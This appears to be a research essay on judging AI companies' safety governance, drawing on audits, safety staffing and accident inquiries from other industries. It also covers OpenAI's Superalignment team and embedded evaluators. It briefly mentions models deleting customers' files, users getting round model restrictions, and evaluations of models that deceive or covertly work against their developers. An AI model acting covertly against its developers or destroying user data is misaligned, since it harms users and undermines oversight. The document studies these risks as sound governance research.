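| Study of Responsible Care | Years | Plants | Finding |
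|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members cut emissions more slowly, but not significantly so with fixed effects |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership reduced serious accidents by 69.3%, or by much less when matching plants |
| Li and colleagues (peer-reviewed version) | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Compulsory audits had no significant effect on serious accidents |

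Li and colleagues conclude that audits help where a voluntary programme is failing and add little where it already works. Explosions cost a company money, so it has a reason to follow a safety code even if nobody checks, but it has less reason to keep an expensive promise to reduce pollution. Their conclusion fits the results better than the simpler idea that only audited programmes work, but it is tentative because serious accidents are so rare that a real benefit from auditing would be hard to detect.

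Audits also affect which organisations join a programme. An unsafe factory has to change its practices before it can pass an OHSAS 18001 audit, so certification costs it more than it costs a factory that is already safe. This difference in cost meets Spence's condition for an informative signal, and it may explain why the standard attracted safer workplaces. By contrast, joining Responsible Care in the 1990s required a self-assessment that a heavy polluter could complete as easily as a cleaner company.

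An auditor also needs some means of enforcing its findings. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, whose self-monitoring body, INPO, has twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. According to Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, the nuclear industry's self-regulation was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The threat of closure may not be the only reason for this success, since the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

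### Applying the results to an AI company's policy

The American result for OHSAS 18001 shows that a formal programme can indicate better safety, but it gives little reason to rely on an AI policy that nobody outside the company has checked. The 20% estimate is for workplaces that let auditors in and had enough injuries each year for managers to see whether their procedures worked. An AI company can similarly count security breaches or harmful answers from its models, and a well-audited programme might reduce these, but the company has no such record of catastrophes to show whether its procedures prevent them.

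Lo and colleagues' findings apply to AI companies mainly as a warning about selection. The certified companies in their study had far fewer violations than the industry average but were no better at the outset than companies of similar size and profitability. AI companies with a published framework are mostly large and well known, and may look more careful than small developers simply because they can afford more staff. A fair comparison would be with companies that have similar resources but no framework, of which there are very few.

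Responsible Care before 2005 is a closer precedent for an uncertified framework. The industry adopted it while under public suspicion, and members set their own targets and graded themselves. AI companies also choose most of their own danger thresholds and usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached one. The findings on pollution are more relevant to catastrophic risk, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. For problems that cost the company money directly, such as a model deleting a customer's files, the findings on accidents are slightly more encouraging.

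The comparison with Responsible Care has limits. The programme covered a whole trade association, including companies that may have joined for its lobbying and accepted the code as a condition of membership. An AI company that publishes a framework voluntarily has made a more deliberate choice. The public can also criticise a framework line by line, whereas the chemical companies sent their self-assessments to their own association. California can now fine a company that breaks its framework, a penalty that early members of Responsible Care did not face for breaking their code.

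As laws start to require audits of AI developers, researchers will be able to run a test like the one in the chemical industry. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, so they could begin recording outcomes such as skipped tests now. They would need to separate failures that hurt the company from failures that mainly hurt others, because audits appeared to matter more for the second kind in the chemical studies. The hardest part will be finding a comparison group. Chemical companies could stay outside the trade association, but if the law covers every large AI developer, researchers will have to compare those developers with smaller companies or with developers in other countries.

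## Counting safety staff and measuring their authority

Outsiders often ask how many safety staff an AI company has, but the leading companies do not publish a figure. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), reprinted in Mint, reported an outside estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. By that estimate, these staff made up at most 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

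### Where the estimate came from

Olson first asked the companies, which declined to give numbers. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping the tools secure or preventing harm to users' mental health. It looked beyond obvious job titles and included some people called only "member of technical staff". It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

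The estimate could be too high or too low. Bug bounty hunters are often not employees, so counting them makes the safety workforce look bigger than it is. But Glass.ai could not find people who say little about their work online, and Olson accepts that it probably missed some staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that 119, its share of the total, "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

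Olson suggests that this secrecy may mean safety is a lower priority than the companies claim. The companies may also want to hide their staffing from competitors. Because all four withheld the figure, their refusal doesn't help distinguish between them. It does weaken their objection to the estimate, because each could have corrected it by giving its own figure.

A few months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked a more precise question in the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked companies to list their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers in each, counting each person once. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had not published a safety framework, gave a figure. It answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping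 users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, Anthropic named four areas of research "and more", and Meta named its teams. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind.

### How the definition changes the share

Glass.ai and the companies could both be right, because they may define safety work differently. The table shows an invented company with 2,000 employees. Each row includes everyone in the rows above it.

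| Work counted as safety (invented numbers) | Safety staff | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing catastrophes from future models | 40 | 2% |
| Also testing current models for dangerous abilities | 70 | 3.5% |
| Also building filters and monitoring misuse | 150 | 7.5% |
| Also protecting the company's computers and models from theft | 230 | 11.5% |
| Also engineers who do some safety work | 330 | 16.5% |

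The last row adds 400 engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety, equivalent to 100 full-time staff. If the company counted all 400, it could claim 630 safety staff, or 31.5% of its workforce. A company that wants to impress outsiders will prefer the wider definitions, so companies' own figures are comparable only if they all use the same definition.

Real counts have this problem too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of people working in the field, listed 25 full-time staff at one research centre. Someone who worked there commented that perhaps a quarter of them did work specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

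The number of safety staff can also rise while their share falls. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 technical staff, including the 150 in the third row, and 1,000 people in sales and other jobs. A year later it has 1,400 technical staff, of whom 210 work on safety, and 2,600 others. The company can say that its safety staff grew by 40%, and a critic can say that their share of the workforce fell from 7.5% to 5.25%. Safety staff are still 15% of technical staff, so the balance between safety and other technical work has not changed.

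Something similar may be happening at the largest AI companies. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, sales and related jobs rose over about a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures count advertised jobs, not employees, but hiring in this pattern could reduce safety staff as a share of all employees even if no safety team is cut. It is therefore better to compare the number of safety staff with the number of technical staff than with the total number of employees.

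Even an accurate count of safety staff would be a poor measure of what they achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the Google DeepMind work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. A small safety team might also do important work, but it may need other people in the company to act on its findings. Studies of construction firms, banks and other employers give some idea of how much that support matters.

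### Safety advisers on building sites

*Superior safety performance* (Cameron, Hare and Duff, 2007) compared 101 British building contractors, which together employed about 200,000 site workers. It measured safety by annual reportable accidents per 100,000 workers. Firms with more safety staff per worker did not have lower accident rates, although earlier studies had found that they did.

The researchers then estimated each safety adviser's salary from their qualifications and experience, and divided each firm's total by its turnover. Firms with higher estimated spending relative to turnover had somewhat fewer accidents (a correlation of −0.25). The researchers attribute the difference between the two results to competence, but they had also switched from dividing by the number of workers to dividing by turnover, which may explain some of the difference.

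Authority made a bigger difference. The 28 firms where at least one safety adviser could give orders averaged 745 accidents per 100,000 workers, compared with 1,909 at the 73 firms where safety staff could only give advice. A few firms with very high rates exaggerate the gap, but the medians were also far apart, at 606 and 1,111. Advisers who could give orders also held senior positions, so the result may reflect their rank as well as their formal power.

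Firm size may explain some of the gap. Contractors with a turnover above £100 million averaged 618 accidents per 100,000 workers, while those below £25 million averaged 2,443. If large firms were more likely to let safety staff give orders, firms that did so would have looked safer even if the authority made no difference. Size clearly affected another of the study's comparisons. Firms with their own safety staff had far fewer accidents than firms that used only outside consultants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among small firms alone. Cameron and colleagues did not report a similar check for the authority of safety staff.

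In *An analysis of safety advisor roles and site safety performance*, a later paper on the 101 contractors, Cameron, Hare and Duff (2013) conclude that what safety staff do matters more than how many there are. The data are consistent with that but do not show that hiring more staff is useless. A firm may hire safety advisers because it has had many accidents, which would hide any benefit when researchers compare firms at a single point in time.

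### Risk officers at banks

Banks are in some ways a closer comparison for AI companies, because their risk managers try to prevent rare, very large losses while colleagues earn bonuses for taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large bank holding companies that together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank on whether it had an officer responsible for risk across the whole company, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk. They took the information from annual reports and other public filings, so an outsider could have done the same.

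Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. In 2007 and 2008, during the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and a smaller proportion of bad loans. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 74 banks, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that banks with high scores in 2006 had held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

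Ellul and Yerramilli found that, in data from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This held with fixed effects, so permanent differences between banks cannot explain it. They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers", simply to satisfy regulators. Their finding suggests that not every bank does this, because scores would then be unrelated to losses.

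A strong risk function may also be a sign of a cautious culture. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli think this fits the idea that a bank's business model, or risk culture, determines both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk managers. They believe strong risk managers also reduce risk directly, but acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. An outsider who only wants to identify cautious banks can use the score under either explanation.

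Pay may be another sign of standing. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and others, which measured the risk manager's share of the combined pay of a lender's five best-paid executives. Where that share was larger, borrowers defaulted on fewer of the lender's mortgages. Unlike salary alone, this share compares the risk manager with the people whose decisions they may have to challenge.

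OpenAI advertised base pay of up to $555,000 a year for a "head of preparedness", who would be responsible for preparing for the risks of its AI systems. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, describes the appointment as part of a competition for talent between technology companies. The salary may therefore reflect the job market more than the holder's influence. Outsiders would learn more about that influence by comparing the salary with what OpenAI pays the people who run its products.

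### Giving somebody the job

In its reply to Olson, Anthropic raises the question of whether safety works better as everybody's responsibility or as one group's job. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied a similar choice in corporate diversity programmes in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They combined annual government data from 1971 to 2002 on the workforces of 708 private American workplaces with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of programme.

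Programmes that made a person or group responsible for progress, such as diversity staff, committees and affirmative action plans, led to the broadest increases in the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Training managers to recognise their biases and evaluating them on diversity had the least effect. Training and the other programmes worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for progress.

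Kalev and colleagues draw on Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling to explain this. A manager with production quotas and financial targets will tend to neglect a shared goal that is nobody's main job. A specialist can keep checking progress and remind managers when they fall behind. Federal rules required government contractors to give their affirmative action officer authority, resources and access to top management.

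The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because progress on diversity is much easier to count. The government data also put nearly all managers in one category, so they could not show whether the programmes helped anyone reach the top jobs. Still, the findings suggest that a company that spreads safety work across its staff also needs some people whose main job is safety. Anthropic appears to do both, judging by the specialist teams it listed for the Future of Life Institute. Neither its reply to Olson nor its list of teams shows whether those specialists can change a decision.

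### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a prominent leader and a public promise of resources, but it lasted less than a year. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", meaning the computing power used to train and run AI models.

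*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI gave it much less in the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

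The promise was also unclear. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final allocation. Because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured, the team's share would have shrunk anyway as the company bought more. For instance, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team could expect 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company then had 400 units to use in the third year, the team's 5 units would be 1.25% of that year's total.

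Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work. According to the sources, he had been the only team member with enough political influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

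Both leaders resigned in May 2024. According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Leike complained that OpenAI had not given the team enough resources or enough say over the company's work. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

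Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources' agreement with each other is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise by then, since a large final allocation was still possible. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach based more on testing models under development. They may have lost faith in the team's research rather than in safety, but that would not explain why executives had been turning down the team's requests while publicly committed to supporting it.

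If the 25 researchers had gone on doing safety work in other teams, OpenAI's safety headcount would not have changed, even though their group had lost its leaders and its claim to a budget. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

Small staff changes can also matter more than they appear to. The blogger Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a week in 2026 when the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and the company fired three safety researchers. Those four people are about 1% of the 373 that Glass.ai found.

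### What would show authority

The clearest sign that safety staff have authority is a veto that product managers and senior executives cannot easily override. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a deployment decision.

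A company could strengthen its safety staff's position while leaving the final decision with the chief executive. For example, it might require the chief executive to explain to the board in writing each decision to overrule the staff. Directors, and perhaps a court, could later examine those explanations.

The Superalignment case suggests that a credible compute budget would state the amount in fixed units and the quarter in which the team would receive it. The company would also report how much compute the team requested and how much it received, and say who can take it back. If a product team can borrow the chips before every launch, the safety team loses them when it most needs to run tests.

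The reporting line matters because staff may hesitate to challenge whoever decides their pay and promotion. A head of safety who reports to the head of product has to oppose their own boss to object to a launch. They would be freer to object if they could take concerns directly to the board and only the board could dismiss them. Even then, access to the board is of little use if the directors never act on those concerns.

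The best evidence would be a record of decisions that safety staff changed. A company could log each time safety staff asked for a delay, more tests or stronger safeguards, what managers decided and how long any delay lasted. The proportion of requests granted would not be enough on its own. Suppose safety staff at one company make 20 requests in a year and managers grant 12, while at another they make two and managers grant both. The second company has the higher rate, but its staff may have learned to ask only for things that managers already wanted. An auditor could check for this by comparing the log with the test results and asking staff which objections they had decided not to raise.

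## What accident inquiries and on-site assessments found

Investigators with inside access to an organisation can compare its policies and safety statistics with what its managers decided, but they often get that access only after a disaster. The visible signs of safety had been reassuring before BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005 and before a British military aircraft caught fire in flight in 2006. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, however, its crew had described serious problems in a confidential survey.

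### Falling injury rates at BP

The Texas City explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, which former Secretary of State James Baker chaired. The panel examined safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety, which concerns falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once.

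BP had a stated goal of "no accidents, no harm to people", internal standards for managing dangerous processes, regular audits and many staff who supported process safety. Its injury rates were improving, and its managers took this as evidence that process safety was acceptable. But a company can reduce falls and vehicle accidents without making its equipment less likely to explode. BP tracked some figures related to the risk of a major accident but, according to Baker and colleagues, apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated.

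The audits mainly checked that BP had the management systems the law required. BP does not seem to have used the audits to find out whether those systems worked. Auditors reported some of the same problems more than once, and equipment inspections were overdue. BP had many process safety staff, but its refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety, so here too a count of safety staff would have shown little about how much authority they had. Head office had also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, which may have made the refineries less safe.

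BP's directors had some of the same difficulty as outsiders. Managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company, so the formal reports that reached the head of the refining and marketing division no longer showed each refinery separately. Baker and colleagues describe a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they did.

The panel found a different safety culture at each of the five BP refineries. At Cherry Point, workers and managers had a very open and trusting relationship, and at Carson the relationship was generally good. The panel did not find such trust at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Judging the refineries by BP's corporate policy would not have revealed these differences.

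### A survey on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. From 12 to 16 March, a contractor had surveyed at least 40 of the crew in confidence, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010). Transocean had asked for the survey. The safety consultancy Lloyd's Register said in a statement to Energy Voice that Transocean wanted to understand its safety culture and assess its equipment.

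*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), a New York Times article, reports that many workers on the rig said they feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems. They also said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig," and some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One worker said the rig had not been in dry dock in nine years and added, "We can only work around so much." These answers clearly show the conflict between safety and output that defines safety culture.

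There had been other warnings. Two months before the explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive told Transocean that its North Sea operations had a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010). In December 2009, oil and gas had flowed up a well onto a Transocean rig in the North Sea before a safety device stopped it. The CSB later found that Transocean had not fully shared what it learned with workers elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

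More than two years after the explosion, Transocean said in its reply to the CSB that it was "gratified" that the agency had recognised its commitment to personal safety. That commitment had little to do with why the well blew out. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that the causes of large accidents can be mostly unrelated to those that occupational safety programmes address.

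The crew's answers were far more informative than Transocean's record on personal safety, and nobody had collected them with the disaster in mind. But investors and regulators could not have used them, because Transocean had not published them. Workers probably answered more honestly because they were promised confidentiality, and they could be less honest in a public survey that names the rig.

### Paperwork for the Nimrod

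On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. According to a summary of the government inquiry in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had an independent role.

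Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod inquiry, said in a speech published as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the safety case project had missed obvious risks while producing a large amount of paper claiming that the aircraft was safe. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete and found what they expected to find. An outsider would have seen a detailed document, an experienced manufacturer and an independent participant.

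Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave arguing that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He was criticising how people had used the method, but did not think it worthless. The presence of a safety case therefore indicated very little, but an expert could have seen from its contents that something was wrong. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should also have been a warning.

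AI companies may make the same assumption. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, its staff may write the risk assessment for the eleventh as though they already knew the model was safe. A reader could look for evidence that the assessment might have reached a different conclusion, such as a result that would have stopped the release and a test that could have produced that result.

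### What disasters alone cannot show

The faults that inquiries describe may also be common in organisations that never have a disaster. Baker and colleagues found serious weaknesses at all five BP refineries, although only one had suffered the explosion that led to their review. Haddon-Cave found problems with a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, so the Nimrod was not unusual in having a poor one. Studying disasters alone therefore cannot show which faults are useful warning signs.

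Investigators also judge earlier decisions knowing what happened next. Postponing maintenance looks reckless if the equipment later explodes, when it might otherwise have looked like ordinary scheduling. The Baker panel was partly protected against this because its charter barred it from assigning blame and required it to look beyond the accident. The panel also said it had too little information to judge whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety. But its report concentrates on deficiencies that BP could correct, so it is not a balanced description of the company.

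"Poor culture" can also become a label for whatever went wrong. Norway introduced the idea of a health, safety and environment culture into its petroleum regulations in 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who attribute an accident to poor culture may stop looking for its causes too early. Workers might have ignored a procedure, for instance, because it was impossible to follow with the equipment they had. The paper suggests that blaming culture for widespread non-compliance may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing the rules.

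Evidence collected before an accident avoids part of this problem. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* tests a survey's predictive value by comparing 2003 results from Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a 2004 gas blowout there that nearly became a major accident. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) attribute the blowout to a culture that subjected safety-critical work to business targets, but they also credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. A single average survey score could hardly capture both the weakness and the strength. If a survey and an investigation disagree, the investigation is not necessarily right, because only the investigators judged the culture knowing that a blowout had happened.

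A proper comparison would also need accident-free organisations. In a hypothetical study, researchers could match 20 refineries that had a disaster with 60 of similar size, age and equipment that did not. Assessors would see only evidence from before the disasters and would not know which refineries had one.

| Finding (invented numbers) | Refineries with a disaster | Refineries without one | Likelihood ratio |
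|---|---|---|---|
| Audits checked only that procedures existed | 16 of 20 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 1.14 |
| Workers feared reporting mistakes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 3 |

An inquiry into the 20 disasters alone would find that superficial audits were more common than fear among workers. The comparison shows that fear is a much better warning sign. It could take decades to collect 20 disasters in one industry, so researchers would probably have to include near misses such as Snorre A. For AI companies, they would have to rely entirely on near misses.

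### The panel at Boeing

Congress ordered the expert panel's review of Boeing in a 2020 law reforming how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The panel did not have to explain a particular accident. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024), the review was already under way when a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The experts published their report seven weeks later, so the accident could have influenced how they wrote it.

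Boeing had a formal safety management system, which the FAA required it to adopt in 2015 as part of a settlement, according to Senator Cantwell's office. To see how the system worked in practice, an FAA expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, used seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. The panel did not find "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's description, as quoted in NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture Inadequate and Confusing*.

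The panel also reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and everyone else. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who check the company's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Senior managers approve a company's published policies and usually speak for it in public, so where such a gap exists, outsiders are likely to hear only the managers' side.

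The experts found that Boeing kept changing its safety training and procedures, which confused employees. Frequent revision can look like diligence to outsiders, and sometimes it is. AI companies revise their frameworks often because their models change quickly. An assessor could check whether this confuses staff by asking a few engineers which version applies to their current project.

The report had 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA agreed with all of the recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). An assessment like this is more useful for describing a company than for ranking it against others. The panel did not conduct the same 250 interviews at another aircraft manufacturer, so its report cannot show whether the gap at Boeing was unusually large.

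### Checking one kind of evidence against another

The Boeing and Baker panels both used more than one method. The Baker panel visited the refineries, held public meetings, interviewed workers and managers, surveyed the workforce, read company documents and sent technical consultants to review process safety. Each method has weaknesses that another can expose. In the invented case below, assessors visit an AI company whose policy lets any researcher ask for a launch to be delayed.

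| Method | What the assessors learn (invented case) | Why they need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The log contains no requests for a delay in two years | Staff may have had no concerns, or may have kept quiet |
| Interviews | Three researchers say their manager talked them out of a request | They may be untypical or have a grievance |
| Survey | 45% of researchers but 10% of managers think a request would harm a career | The answers do not show whether this has ever happened |
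| Observation | Nobody at a launch meeting mentions a failed test until an assessor asks | People may behave differently when assessors are present |

The empty log could mean that the company is careful or that its staff are afraid, but the interviews and survey make fear more likely. The assessors could then check the log against the company's test results.

Agreement between methods is most convincing when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Three interviews arranged by the same manager are therefore not much more convincing than one. Overdue inspections are a useful check on what people at the refinery say, because whether an inspection is overdue does not depend on anyone's opinion of the management. When methods disagree, assessors should not simply average the results. At Boeing, for example, the disagreement between managers and staff was one of the main findings.

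### Supervising culture at Dutch banks

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), made this kind of assessment part of its regular supervision. According to DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the bank launched it in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis convinced it that figures and facts were no longer enough.

DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* compares an organisation to an iceberg. Supervisors can see behaviour directly, but group dynamics and mindset lie below the surface. This resembles Schein's three levels of culture, except that DNB starts with what people do. Schein would call a policy that gives the chief risk officer a seat on the board an artifact, while a DNB supervisor would want to know whether the other directors listen when that officer disagrees.

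DNB had completed about 50 examinations across the financial sector by 2015, and over roughly the next eight years it examined 19 Dutch and foreign banks. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* says that existing concerns prompted most of the bank examinations. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the results do not describe the average bank, and a bank with a weak culture and no obvious problems might escape attention.

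Two DNB researchers conclude in *From reflex to reflection* that things have certainly improved, although directors still need to spend more time on reflection. This is the supervisor's judgement of banks it had tried to improve. Other reforms after 2008 also affected how banks behaved, so it is hard to tell whether DNB's examinations caused the improvement without a comparison with similar banks it did not examine.

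Steven Maijoor, DNB's own chair of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part", because supervision is ultimately about behaviour and governance affects behaviour. His view has a practical advantage, because a supervisor can tell a bank to give its risk officer more time in board meetings and check that it has done so, but can't order directors to change their assumptions.

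### A risk-culture measure for AI companies

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary code under the European Union's AI Act, includes a measure in its safety chapter to promote a "healthy risk culture". This makes culture an explicit subject of regulation for AI, as it already was for Dutch banks and Norwegian oil companies.

But a signatory also has to describe its safety measures in its framework, where culture can easily become one more section to fill in. METR's (2025) template framework, which is based on the Code, has a section on promoting a healthy risk culture between sections on resources and on responding to serious incidents. A company could fill that section with a few sentences about its values.

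The older cases suggest some indicators that would be harder to fake. An outside body could survey staff, and the company could report the share in each department who say they can raise a concern without harming their career. It could also report how many concerns staff raised and whether those who raised them were still in their jobs a year later. The number of concerns should not have a target, because a rise could mean more problems or less fear of speaking up.

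### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These "embedded evaluators" could come closer to the Boeing panel than anything the AI industry has had. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they would follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak to employees and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in that conclusion because it does this kind of work.

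The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators said embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. BP paid for the Baker panel, which still published severe criticism of the company, so payment alone doesn't determine whether an assessor is independent. Accenture's independence is harder to establish because it also has a continuing commercial relationship to protect.

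As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the best-known terms at each company.

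| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others |
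| What the company can hold back | It can redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture from reports | It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The information on OpenAI's terms comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics quoted in these articles also object that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI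 replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right, judging by the published terms. The agreements could still produce good technical work, because the projects ITPro describes do not require company-wide access. They cover whether models work covertly against their developers, monitoring, and the quality of OpenAI's tests.

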